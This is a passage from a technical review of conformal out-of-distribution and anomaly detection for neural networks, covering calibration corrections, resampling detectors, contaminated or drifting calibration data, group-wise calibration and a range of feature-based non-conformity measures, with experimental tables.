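With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the added amount is 0.039, which is harmless for a p-value of 0.5 but ruinous for one of 0.001. The Simes version, from a generalised form of an inequality by R. J. Simes, adds little to the smallest p-values and more to the large ones, which nobody acts on. With h = n/2, its limits are

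bᵢ = 1 − [δ × the product of (n + 1 − i − j)/(n − j) over j = 0, 1, …, h − 1]^(1/h).

For i = 1 the product is 1, so b₁ = 1 − δ^(2/n). With the same n and δ, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 rises to 0.0377.

However large n is, a Simes-corrected test at ε = 0.05 flags at most about 3.75% of normal inputs on average. The Monte Carlo version avoids this strictness. At each point, it takes the smaller of the Simes limit and another limit that is accurate for large n. It then uses many simulated sets of uniform numbers to adjust the combined list until it meets the condition. The simulation takes a few seconds for n up to 10,000. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the two versions give almost identical small p-values.

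The next table shows the effect of the corrections at ε = 0.05, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. The last column is an illustration in which normal scores follow a standard bell curve and anomalies score two standard deviations higher on average.

| Correction | Smallest p-value | An alarm requires a score above the | Average false-alarm rate | Power in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 50th largest | 5.0% | 64% |
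| Beta law, for ε = 0.05 only | not applicable | 41st largest | 4.1% | 60% |
| Simes | 0.0046 | 33rd largest | 3.3% | 56% |
| DKWM | 0.040 | 11th largest | 1.1% | 39% |

The second row is for a user who fixes one alarm level in advance. The Beta law then gives the threshold directly, and the correction is smaller because the guarantee covers only that level. The full correction is justified when the user wants to see the results before choosing ε, since it holds for all levels simultaneously. It does not also cover choosing between several non-conformity measures.

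### Benchmark figures from finite test sets

The conformal AUROC of Novello and colleagues uses the same correction to compute upper bounds on false-alarm rates. A benchmark has only a finite set of normal test images, so an ordinary AUROC can be too high by luck. On OpenOOD, a large benchmark of OOD detectors for image classifiers, requiring 99% confidence that the false-alarm rate is not understated lowers AUROC by roughly one or two points. Researchers in this field often claim a new best result on a margin of less than one point.

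When two detectors have nearly equal scores, the correction can reverse their order. With a 200-class version of ImageNet as the normal data and similar-looking OOD images, the detector OpenMax led ODIN 80.40 to 80.32 before the correction and trailed it 78.82 to 78.85 afterward. On ADBench, a benchmark of mostly smaller, non-image datasets, the corrections were generally larger and varied more between datasets.

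This is a good argument for caution when certifying a single detector, but a weaker one when comparing two. Both detectors are tested on the same normal images, so they share some random error, and correcting each one separately overstates the uncertainty about which is better. The correction also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the finite sample of anomalies and from the choice of anomalies.

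### When normal data are scarce

A user with a few hundred normal inputs cannot easily spare half of them for calibration. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* defines three ways to use all N normal inputs for both purposes:

- The leave-one-out detector fits N measures, each to all the normal inputs except one, and scores the missing input with that measure.
- The cross-conformal detector is the version with folds described earlier. It needs far fewer fits, but each measure has somewhat less training data.
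- The bootstrap detector draws many samples of size N with replacement and fits a measure to each. A given input is missing from about 37% of the samples, and the median of the measures fitted to those samples can serve as its score.

Each detector comes in two versions. The simple version fits one final measure to all N inputs and uses it to score new ones. The "plus" version keeps the earlier measures. If s₋ᵢ is the measure, or combination of measures, that has not seen normal input Xᵢ, its p-value is

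p(x) = (1 + number of i with s₋ᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ s₋ᵢ(x)) / (N + 1).

Each comparison in this formula uses the same measure to compute both scores. The simple version scores the new input with a measure fitted to slightly more data than the measures used for the calibration scores. That version is reliable only if adding or removing a few inputs barely changes the measure.

None of the six versions has the split method's exact guarantee. For the leave-one-out plus version, however, a counting argument shows that a normal input gets a p-value of at most ε with probability at most 2ε, provided that the order of the data does not affect the fitting. The argument compares every pair of inputs among the N normal ones and a new normal one. A measure fitted to all the other inputs scores the pair, and the input with the higher score wins. The new input gets a p-value of at most ε only if it wins at least (1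 − ε)(N + 1) comparisons. Since two inputs cannot both win the comparison between them, fewer than 2ε(N + 1) inputs can win that many, and the new input is as likely as any other to be among them.

The experiments used eight tables of ordinary measurements rather than network features. They controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, at 10%. This requires smaller p-values than a single test at ε = 0.1, so it favours methods with many calibration scores. With a nearest-neighbour measure, the split method caught 7% of anomalies on the smallest dataset (223 records), and the bootstrap plus version caught 64%. On a dataset with 6,435 records, the split method caught 35% and the resampling methods 36% to 37%. The resampling methods' advantage therefore came mainly from avoiding very coarse p-values, and it nearly disappeared once the split method had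 enough data.

Resampling did not always help, even on small data. With another measure, the isolation forest, the split method caught 23% of anomalies on one dataset of 367 records, while the bootstrap plus version caught 19%. In one clear failure, a simple bootstrap detector had a false discovery rate of 18.9% against a target of 10%. The paper argues for the plus versions on theoretical grounds, but they have to store all the fitted measures and run each one on every new input.

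The Python package nonconform (2026 version, described by Hennhöfer and colleagues) implements the split, cross-conformal, leave-one-out and bootstrap methods, as well as the calibration-conditional corrections. Only the split method works with an already trained network. According to the package's documentation on compatible detectors, some detectors in PyOD, a widely used Python library, do not apply a fixed function to new inputs after training, so conformal p-values computed from them are invalid however good the calibration data are.

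### The network's own training images

The images used to train the network are plentiful and readily available, but calibrating on them may cause too many false alarms, as explained earlier. The size of this effect depends on the network and the non-conformity measure.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) presents PLUM, a test for object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and name its class. PLUM uses the features inside a box to decide whether the object belongs to a known class. Lee, Park and Kang took the calibration boxes from the detector's training images but built the non-conformity measure from different images, so the calibration images had been used to train the network but not to build the measure.

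They then ran PLUM on boxes from new images of known objects. For 31 groups of boxes, at alarm levels of 1%, 5% and 10%, they compared the observed false-alarm rate with the 95% range expected from the Beta law and the size of the test sample. Of the 93 rates, 23 were below their range and none was above, while chance alone would put about five outside. Calibrating on training images thus seems to have made the test raise too few false alarms in some groups, although the usual worry is that it will raise too many. The comparison is approximate because the calculation treats boxes in the same image as independent when they are related.

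This result is reassuring, but it covers only one measure on two object detectors, both with ResNet-50 backbones. A measure computed from layers that training fits more closely might behave differently. Anyone who calibrates on training images should check the false-alarm rate on fresh normal images. If there are enough fresh images for a precise check, calibrating on them instead is simpler.

### Tuning on the calibration set

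A detector usually has settings, such as which layer to read or how many nearest neighbours to use. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that the scoring function must not adapt to the calibration data, but they do not measure what happens when it does.

Suppose a user has 100 calibration inputs, sets ε to 0.1 and tries 20 equally good measures. The user calibrates each one and keeps the one that catches the most anomalies in a test collection. This will tend to be the measure whose threshold came out lowest by chance, which also flags the most normal inputs. If the 20 false-alarm rates vary independently, the highest is typically about 16% under the Beta law. With 10,000 calibration inputs it would be under 11%. In practice the measures are usually related, which reduces the effect, but a user may also try far more than 20 combinations of settings.

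The user should tune every setting on normal data outside the calibration set, and run the calibration once, after the settings are fixed. The tuning data can come from the proper training set or from a third portion kept for the purpose.

### Anomalies hidden in the calibration set

Large collections of "normal" data often contain unnoticed anomalies, which usually make a conformal test more conservative. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs are anomalies and all 30 score higher than any normal input. At ε = 0.05 the threshold is the 50th largest score, which is only the 20th largest among the 970 normal ones. The false-alarm rate therefore falls to about 2.1%, and the detector misses anomalies that it would have caught with clean data.

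*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* gives a general bound. If the calibration set contains n₀ normal inputs and n₁ anomalies, the false-alarm rate is at most

ε − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − ε − F),

where F is the expected share of the hidden anomalies that score at or below the threshold. If the anomalies scored like normal inputs, F would be close to 1 − ε and the contamination would have almost no effect. If they tend to score higher, F is smaller and the test is too strict.

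The false-alarm rate can exceed ε only if the hidden anomalies score lower than normal inputs. Even then, the bound limits the increase, because F cannot exceed 1. In the example, 30 anomalies that all score lower than every normal input would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to only 5.15%. The main risk from a small amount of contamination is therefore a loss of power.

The threat is greatest when ε is lower than the share of anomalies in the calibration set. With the 30 high-scoring anomalies and ε = 0.02, the threshold is the 20th largest score, which belongs to an anomaly. The detector catches a new anomaly of the same kind only if its score ranks in the top 20 of the 31 anomalies, which happens 65% of the time, even though the measure separates normal inputs from anomalies perfectly.

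In Label-Trim, the paper's own method, a person inspects the m highest-scoring calibration inputs and removes only the real anomalies. Deleting the highest scores without inspection would also remove some unusual normal inputs and lower the threshold too far. Label-Trim keeps every normal input, so the distribution of normal scores remains intact. If m is at most ε(n + 1), the false-alarm rate exceeds ε by at most about 1/(n₀ + 1), as long as any anomalies left behind tend to score high.

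The paper tested these methods on image features from a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and six other collections as anomalies. The non-conformity measure was a nearest-neighbour distance, ε was 0.01, and the person could inspect 50 images. The table gives averages over the six collections, with power relative to calibration on the uncleaned data.

| Method | False alarms, 1% contamination | False alarms, 5% contamination | Relative power, 1% contamination | Relative power, 5% contamination |
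|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete the highest scores | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| Perfectly clean data | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |

Deleting the highest scores appears to give the most power, but it does so by flagging up to 3.6 times as many normal images as the user allowed. The paper also tried using the 50 inspections on a random sample and calibrating on the normal images in it. That detector never raised an alarm, because its smallest possible p-value was about 1/51, or 0.02. It is better to remove anomalies from among the most suspicious images in a large calibration set than to replace the set with a small clean one.

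### Normal data that drift

Normal inputs can change after calibration. Suppose 10% of a car's calibration images show night scenes, which tend to score higher. With the same threshold for all images, the detector flags 3% of normal daytime images and 23% of normal night images, for an overall rate of 5%. If night images make up half of the normal inputs in winter, the overall rate rises to 13%, although the network and the threshold have not changed.

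If only the mix of normal inputs has changed, a user can correct the p-values by weighting the calibration scores. The weight w(x) is the ratio of how common an input like x is among normal inputs now to how common it was in the calibration data. In the example, night images get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and daytime images a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The p-value becomes

p(x) = (w(x) + sum of w(Xᵢ) over calibration inputs with Sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (w(x) + sum of w(Xᵢ) over all calibration inputs).

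This reduces to the ordinary formula when all the weights are equal. If the weights are correct, the average false-alarm guarantee holds for the new mix. But weighting makes the calibration set less informative. By a standard measure of effective sample size, 1,000 images with these weights are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones.

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe two limits of this correction. First, the user rarely knows the weights and has to estimate them, for example by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, so the guarantee depends on how good the estimates are. Second, the calibration data must include examples of everything that is now normal. If the calibration set had no night images, the user would have to collect some, because weighting cannot add them.

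Weighting also assumes that the meaning of "normal" has stayed the same. If a new model of car appears on the roads, someone has to decide whether it is an anomaly or a normal object that the calibration set now needs to include.

Drift can also go unnoticed. An increase in alarms might come from drift or from more anomalies, and the p-values alone do not show which. Drift towards lower scores causes no extra alarms, but makes the test more conservative than intended. Regularly repeating the earlier check on inputs known to be normal would reveal both kinds of drift. The nonconform package can also track the p-values over time and signal when a stream no longer matches its calibration data, but the user must decide whether to recalibrate or retrain.

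### Calibration within groups

The example with night images has a problem even before winter. The overall false-alarm rate is the promised 5%, but almost half of the false alarms come from the tenth of the images taken at night. A user can prevent this by comparing each new input only with calibration inputs from its own group. If group g has n_g calibration inputs, the p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores in group g that are at least s(x)) / (n_g + 1).

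The usual rank argument then applies within each group, so each group's false-alarm rate is at most ε on average. The user must be able to identify the group of a new input without knowing whether the input is normal. Time of day meets this requirement, but the true class of an image does not. Using the network's predicted class instead causes other complications.

PLUM applies this idea to object detectors. A small box contains fewer pixels than a large one, and the edge of the image may cut off part of an object. Both affect the features, even if the object belongs to a known class. Lee and colleagues therefore group boxes by size, with four levels, and by whether they touch the image border, which makes eight groups. Their non-conformity measure is a distance from the average features of the known classes.

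They tested it on a ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, trained on either PASCAL-VOC (everyday photographs) or BDD100K (driving scenes). The table gives the lowest and highest false-alarm rates among the groups at ε = 0.05, and the detection rate for unknown objects at 5% false alarms, averaged over two OOD collections.

| Calibration | PASCAL-VOC: false alarms by group | PASCAL-VOC: detection rate | BDD100K: false alarms by group | BDD100K: detection rate |
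|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes together | 0.05% to 20.1% | 19.8% | 0.0% to 36.6% | 61.2% |
| By size | 2.5% to 6.3% | 59.3% | 3.4% to 36.2% | 80.7% |
| By size and border contact | 0.8% to 7.4% | 58.9% | 2.6% to 5.3% | 78.0% |

Grouping tripled the detection rate on PASCAL-VOC without changing the features or the distance. A single calibration set cannot improve how a score ranks inputs, but separate sets can change how inputs from different groups rank against each other. With a single threshold, boxes from high-scoring groups account for most of the permitted false alarms, and an unknown object in a low-scoring group rarely reaches the threshold. The full version of PLUM also removes the remaining effect of box size within each group, which raises the detection rates to 63.3% and 80.9%.

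The choice of groups also matters. Grouping BDD100K boxes by size alone left one group with a false-alarm rate of 36.2%, and only grouping by border contact as well corrected it.

Grouping can also reduce power, because the test can no longer use an object's group as evidence. With another object detector, Deformable DETR, the detection rate on BDD100K fell from 75.4% with a single calibration set to 71.7% with the full version of PLUM. In that experiment, only 2.7% of the known objects touched the border, compared with about a third of the unknown ones. Touching the border was therefore a sign of an unknown object, but a test that compares border boxes only with other border boxes cannot use it. The loss matters less if the unknown objects were at the border only because of how the benchmark was put together, since the higher detection rate would then not have carried over to real driving.

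Each group also needs enough calibration data of its own. At ε = 0.01, the test cannot flag any box in a group with fewer than 99 calibration boxes, and two of the BDD100K groups had only 68 and 97. A PASCAL-VOC group with 362 calibration boxes had a false-alarm rate of 7.5% at ε = 0.05, which is within the range expected by chance for a group of that size. The problem is worse for classifiers with many classes. Dividing 10,000 calibration images equally among the 1,000 ImageNet classes leaves ten per class and a smallest possible p-value of 1/11, so a user would have to merge similar classes or collect far more images.

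## Which non-conformity measures are computed from network features, and what makes one powerful?

A good calibration set controls false alarms, but how many anomalies the test detects depends mainly on the non-conformity measure. If users know the distribution of the anomalies, they can use statistical theory to derive the best measure. They rarely know it, so every measure used in practice amounts to a guess about how anomalies differ from normal inputs.

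### The likelihood ratio

Let f₀(x) be the probability density of an input x among normal inputs, and f₁(x) its density among anomalies. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power than one that flags the inputs with the largest likelihood ratio, f₁(x)/f₀(x). Flagging a small region of inputs adds false alarms in proportion to f₀ and catches anomalies in proportion to f₁, so the most powerful test flags the regions with the highest ratio first and stops when the false-alarm rate reaches ε.

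Suppose each input is a single number x, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for normal inputs or 2 for anomalies. The likelihood ratio is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x. A conformal test uses only the order of the scores, so x itself is an optimal score. With ε = 0.05 and a very large calibration set, the threshold is 1.645 and the power is about 0.64. No test based on x can catch more of these anomalies at that false-alarm rate.

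If the anomalies follow N(−2,1) instead, the same test catches about 0.01% of them. A test that flags x when |x| exceeds 1.96 also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it catches 52% of either kind of anomaly. The first test is still better against anomalies at +2, so no single test is best against all anomalies. When both kinds are equally common, the likelihood ratio rises with |x|, so the second test is best.

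The likelihood ratio is also the best score for some other error limits. In *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) prove that ranking a batch of inputs by likelihood ratio catches the most anomalies when the user limits the ratio of expected false alarms to expected alarms.

A user who knows nothing about the anomalies might assume they are equally likely to fall anywhere in some region of feature space. Then f₁ is constant there, and the likelihood ratio is largest where normal inputs are rarest. Most distance-based measures approximate this rule, and they do badly when anomalies fall where normal inputs are common.

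*Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) thresholds an estimated likelihood ratio directly, without conformal p-values. It addresses a related problem, choosing candidates (such as drug compounds) whose unseen outcomes are likely to exceed a target. Its rule has the best possible power in the limit of large samples if the model behind the ratio is correct, but its error guarantee also holds only in that limit. In anomaly detection, using the estimated ratio as the non-conformity measure keeps the conformal guarantee even when the estimate is poor.

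That guarantee covers only normal inputs and does not ensure power. An adversary who knows the measure and the threshold can search for harmful inputs that score below the threshold. The test misses all of these inputs, but the guarantee still holds because they are not normal. The features also limit power, because if the network gives a normal input and an anomaly the same feature vector, no measure computed from that vector can separate them.

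### Mahalanobis distance

The feature distance that caught 54.51% of house numbers in the 2018 experiment is a Mahalanobis distance. Lee and colleagues compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around their class averages. Written as a non-conformity measure, their score is

s(x) = minimum over classes c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

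The inverse of Σ gives a deviation more weight in directions where normal inputs vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second.

If each class has a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance, the squared distance to a class average rises as the density of that class falls. The measure is then close to the best one for anomalies spread evenly over feature space. It can fail when a class has a different shape. If pictures of cars form two clusters, one for front views and one for side views, their average lies in the empty space between the clusters, and an anomaly near that average looks normal.

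The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version with a separate covariance matrix for each class, which can represent classes of different shapes but needs much more data. ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features, and ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for any class.

Even the shared matrix often has no inverse, because some combinations of features never vary in the training data. *Igeood* (2022) notes that users then substitute a pseudo-inverse, which gives those combinations no weight. A deviation in one of them therefore adds nothing to an input's score, even though it would be strong evidence of an anomaly.

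A small distance can also be suspicious when there are many features. Suppose a network has 768 features, which are independent and follow N(0,1) for normal inputs. Their squared distance from the mean averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. If the features of anomalies have a standard deviation 10% smaller, their squared distance averages about 622. At a false-alarm rate of ε = 0.05, a test that flags only large distances catches practically none of these anomalies, while one that flags both unusually large and unusually small distances catches about 98%.

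### Nearest-neighbour distance

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) assumes no shape for the classes. It scales each feature vector to length 1, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and scores it by the distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors. In the car example, an anomaly between the two clusters would have no close neighbours and so receive a high score.

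The choice of k determines how small a group of normal inputs can be before it looks anomalous. If k is 50 and only 30 training images show a rare type of normal object, the 50th neighbour of a new image of that type must come from a different group. A smaller k avoids this but makes the score more sensitive to a few odd training images. Scaling feature vectors to length 1 discards their original length, so the score will miss an anomaly whose vector points in a normal direction but is unusually short.

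The main drawback of the nearest-neighbour measure is storage. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, it has to store about 2.6 billion numbers and search them for every new input. The Mahalanobis measure stores only about 6 million numbers, for the class averages and the covariance matrix. Keeping a random subset of the training vectors makes the nearest-neighbour search faster but loses some detail.

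This measure is easy to calibrate incorrectly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets its threshold from the k-th-neighbour distances of the same reference images that serve as neighbours. This overlap can make new normal images look too strange, so the calibration images must be separate from the reference images.

### Gram-matrix deviation

Averaging each feature map discards information about which filters respond at the same positions. Suppose two channels both have the values (1, 0, 1, 0) at four positions in an image. If the second were (0, 1, 0, 1) instead, both averages would still be 0.5, but the two filters would never respond at the same position.

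A Gram matrix records this difference. Each entry is the product of two channels' values at each position, summed over all positions. It is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. Chandramouli Sastry and Sageev Oore used these matrices to detect OOD inputs in 2020. For each class, they record the smallest and largest value of every entry among training images. An entry in a new image's matrix adds nothing to the image's score if it falls within the range for the predicted class. Otherwise, it adds its distance to the nearer limit divided by the size of that limit. If the range is 2 to 10, a value of 12 adds 0.2. Sastry and Oore also use matrices computed from higher powers of the channel values, which give more weight to strong responses.

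The measure is sensitive to unusual textures and combinations of patterns, even if each pattern is common by itself. It misses an anomaly if the entries for all channel pairs are within their normal ranges, however rare their combination is. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 different pairs, including each channel paired with itself, so two limits per pair for each of ten classes require storing about 2.6 million numbers for a single power. The original method adds deviations from many layers, but the same formula can score a single layer.

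### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. It is trained on normal inputs, so a poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly. *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders* (Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector of this kind. Its network also predicts the class of the image x and uses that prediction in the reconstruction x̂. The score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², and a second version gives more weight to pixels that strongly affect the predicted class.

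The detector was trained on MNIST, a collection of black-and-white handwritten digits, and reached an AUROC of 99.8% for digits on coloured backgrounds and 100% for house numbers. These tests are easy because the anomalies differ from the normal images in colour and texture. When the anomalies were classes left out of training, the AUROC was 94.3% on MNIST, 84.0% on house numbers and 69.2% on CIFAR-10. Giving extra weight to important pixels did not help in these tests. The detector took a little over 20 milliseconds per image.

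Reconstruction error is a good clue to anomalies that look different overall, but an autoencoder may rebuild unfamiliar objects well if they consist of familiar edges and colours.

The calibration is also flawed because Cai and colleagues compute one reconstruction for each calibration image but average the errors of ten for each new image. Averaging removes some random variation, so normal calibration images and normal new images have different score distributions. This probably makes the test too strict at low alarm levels, but the experiments report only AUROC, which cannot show the problem. Averaging the errors of ten reconstructions for each calibration image as well would correct it.

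A form of reconstruction that takes less computation uses the classifier's own features. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the normal feature vectors vary most, and the score is the length of the part of φ(x) outside the span of these directions. This score can detect deviations that a pseudo-inverse discards, but not an anomaly whose features lie within the span.

### Distance to a learned centre

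Deep support vector data description (deep SVDD) trains a network φ to map normal inputs close to a fixed centre c. Its score is s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖². Storing c takes almost no memory, and scoring a new input takes only one pass through the network.

The training objective has a trivial solution in which the network maps every input, including anomalies, to c. Designers exclude it by restricting the network, for example by removing the constant terms from its layers. However, the objective does not require the network to keep the features that would distinguish a future anomaly. If all normal images show upright digits, a network could reach a low error by ignoring almost everything about their shape.

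Published results for deep SVDD are often modest. In a common test that treats one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, its average AUROC is 64.8%, compared with 58.8% for the one-class support vector machine, an older method without a deep network. Detectors based on transformations reach about 90% in the same test.

### Failure of equivariance, and iDECODe

A function is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output in a predictable way. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same, as when a classifier gives the same answer for a picture of a cat and a slightly rotated copy. A network that learned equivariance from normal data often fails to show it on anomalies. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, AAAI 2022) bases its non-conformity measure on this failure.

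Let M be the network, g a transformation of the input x, and g′ the change that g should cause in the output. The basic score measures the difference between M(g(x)) and g′(M(x)). For a classifier that should be invariant, this can be the squared difference between its outputs before and after the transformation. Another version trains the network to recognise the transformation applied to x and uses the network's error as the score.

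KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, did relatively poorly in these experiments. A network that is uncertain about an anomaly may assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes both before and after a transformation, so the divergence is small even though the network has not recognised the input.

A single transformation gives a noisy score, because an anomaly may behave normally under it by chance. iDECODe draws n random transformations for each input and adds up the n errors. It draws a fresh set from the same distribution for every calibration image and every new image. The pairs of inputs and transformations are therefore exchangeable if the inputs are normal, so the usual rank argument applies to the sums. The method needs only one p-value per input, but at least n passes through the network.

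The main experiment used CIFAR-10 images as the normal data. The network had learned to recognise transformations that scaled an image by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, rotated it by a multiple of 90 degrees and moved its corners by up to 12.5% of its height and width. The table gives the share of OOD images caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| OOD images | Softmax confidence | One transformation | Five transformations | Twenty transformations |
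|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 55.7% | 84.1% | 93.8% | 97.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 66.1% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| ImageNet | 59.1% | 60.7% | 70.3% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.5% | 43.8% | 48.7% | 51.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 52.8% | 88.6% | 99.97% | 100% |

Adding transformations raised power on every OOD set, and most of the gain came from the first five. The comparison with softmax confidence is less clear, because the two scores came from networks trained differently. The advantage also varied greatly. CIFAR-100 contains ordinary objects photographed much like those in CIFAR-10, so a network that recognises an upright horse may also recognise an upright camel. LSUN and Places365 both contain scenes, yet their detection rates are 67.5% and 100%. Content alone does not easily explain this gap, and differences in cropping and resizing may have contributed.

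The ranking by AUROC also differs from the ranking by detection rate in two rows. With 20 transformations, iDECODe detects slightly more LSUN and CIFAR-100 images than softmax confidence does, but its AUROC is 87.9% against 89.9% for LSUN and 79.9% against 83.1% for CIFAR-100.

In the test with one normal CIFAR-10 class, iDECODe had an average AUROC of 91.2% with five transformations and 90.8% with one, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method. Using five transformations instead of one helped much less than in the main experiment. On recordings of everyday sounds, where the transformations hid parts of the time or frequency range, the average AUROC was only 60.1% with 20 transformations. Softmax confidence reached 55.3%, and neither method would make a useful detector. Kaur and colleagues also repeated the calibration five times with 1,000 images each, and the false-alarm rate stayed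 within the chosen level on average.

The last experiment used adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. With five transformations, iDECODe's AUROC was between 95.0% and 96.6% for four kinds of attack on two classifiers. The attacks targeted only the classifiers, so the result is little evidence of how iDECODe would perform against an adversary who knows about it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who devised one of the four attacks, bypassed ten detectors of adversarial images in a separate 2017 paper.

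Transformations can also act on the network instead of the input. For language models, one such score measures how stable an answer remains when dropout randomly switches off parts of the network.

### How the best score depends on the network

The assumptions behind these measures suit some networks better than others. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on small and medium-sized image collections, using VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer fine-tuned from existing weights. It divided the OOD collections into near, middle and far groups by their similarity to the normal images, measured with a separate network. Besides Mahalanobis distance, the comparison includes the following scores.

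| Score | An input looks strange when |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | its largest logit is low |
| Energy | the sum of exp(z) over its logits is small |
| CTM | φ(x) points in a different direction from every class average |
| fDBD | φ(x) is close to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others, relative to its distance from the overall average |
| NNGuide | its energy-based confidence is low and its features differ in direction from those of training images |
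| PCA reconstruction error | much of φ(x) lies outside the main directions of normal features |
| Kernel PCA reconstruction error | the same is true after a nonlinear transformation of the features |
| ViM | the part of φ(x) outside the main directions is large compared with the logits |

On VGG-13, energy and maximum logit were usually among the best scores for near OOD images. For images less similar to the normal data, scores based on feature geometry replaced them, mainly CTM and fDBD, and also NNGuide for the far images. On the transformer, no type of score was consistently best for near images. For the middle group, kernel PCA reconstruction error was among the best on three of the four normal datasets, and for the far group, ViM and related residual scores often did well.

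The training method mattered even when the architecture did not change. One of the methods, Deep Gamblers, lets a classifier decline to answer but penalizes it for doing so. Training VGG-13 this way put Mahalanobis distance and a residual score among the best scores for far images.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to neural collapse. In a strongly collapsed network, the features of each class gather tightly around the class average, and the classifier's weights for that class point in nearly the same direction as the average. The VGG-13 networks were close to this state, while the fine-tuned transformers were not, which may explain the results. Even a small deviation in direction is easy to detect when normal features nearly coincide with their class averages. If the features are more spread out, it may be more informative to check whether an input lies in the part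 of feature space that normal inputs occupy. The evidence is only correlational, because the study did not deliberately vary the degree of collapse.

Feature preparation can affect the result as much as the choice of formula. Scaling the feature vectors to equal length improved Mahalanobis distance in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of the transformer comparisons, but the scaled version still rarely ranked among the best scores there. On a separate set of ImageNet networks, the scaled version was the best score in 34% of comparisons and the original in 6%. On convolutional networks, removing the minor directions of variation before computing the Mahalanobis distance helped in 50 of 64 comparisons.

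They then tried to predict good scores from measurements of collapse alone, without any OOD images for the new network. A model fitted on VGG-13 networks suggested about eight of the 22 scores for each ResNet-18. For near images, the best suggested score had an error 0.93 higher than the best available score, while a fixed choice of CTM had an error 2.08 higher. This comparison favors the method, because the user would still have to find the best of the eight. For random lists of the same length, which share that advantage, the gap was 1.46. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the suggested lists were about as good as random ones.

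These rankings do not translate directly into the power of a conformal test. The study measured performance over all thresholds and compared OOD images only with normal images that the network had classified correctly. A deployed detector also receives normal images that the network misclassifies, which may look unusual too. When the comparison used a single threshold instead, the original winner was still among the best scores in 83% of 48 settings.

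### Choosing a measure without anomalies

A user with no examples of anomalies can compare measures by their average p-value over points spread evenly across the space of possible inputs. A lower average is better, because it means that less of the space looks normal. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) points to earlier work on anomaly detection that used an average p-value as its criterion. The average p-value of normal inputs can't be used to compare measures, since it is close to 0.5 for any valid measure without many ties.

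At alarm level ε, the test accepts every point with a p-value above ε. The average p-value equals the share of the space that the test accepts, averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A measure therefore does well on this criterion if it encloses the normal data in a small region at many alarm levels.

In the example with normal inputs from N(0,1), the average p-value over points spread evenly from −5 to 5 is 0.50 for the score x and about 0.16 for |x|, so |x| is better by this criterion. This is sensible if anomalies could appear on either side. But if they all come from N(2,1), |x| detects 52% of them and x detects 64%. The criterion still relies on a guess about where anomalies are, which is that they are spread evenly.

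The results also depend on the choice of space. Enlarging the range from ±5 to ±50 would change the averages, and rescaling a feature would change which points count as evenly spread. A grid cannot cover 768 dimensions, so the method is practical only after drastically reducing the number of features, which may discard the information that reveals anomalies.

Some experiments use known anomalies to choose a measure. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) compares detectors on a validation set of normal inputs and anomalies, and selects the one that best ranks the anomalies above the normal inputs. This choice does not affect the false-alarm guarantee if the calibration set is separate from the validation set. The selected detector may still perform poorly if future anomalies differ from those in the validation set.

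### Learning a measure from the new inputs

When many new inputs arrive together, they may include anomalies, and AdaDetect, proposed by Marandon and colleagues, uses them to learn its score. It trains a classifier to distinguish the pooled calibration and new inputs from the remaining normal data. An input's score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that it belongs to the pool.

It may seem that a pool consisting mostly of normal inputs would be a poor substitute for labelled anomalies. But if a share γ of the pool is anomalous, the ratio between its density and the normal density is

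((1 − γ)f₀(x) + γf₁(x)) / f₀(x) = (1 − γ) + γ × f₁(x)/f₀(x).

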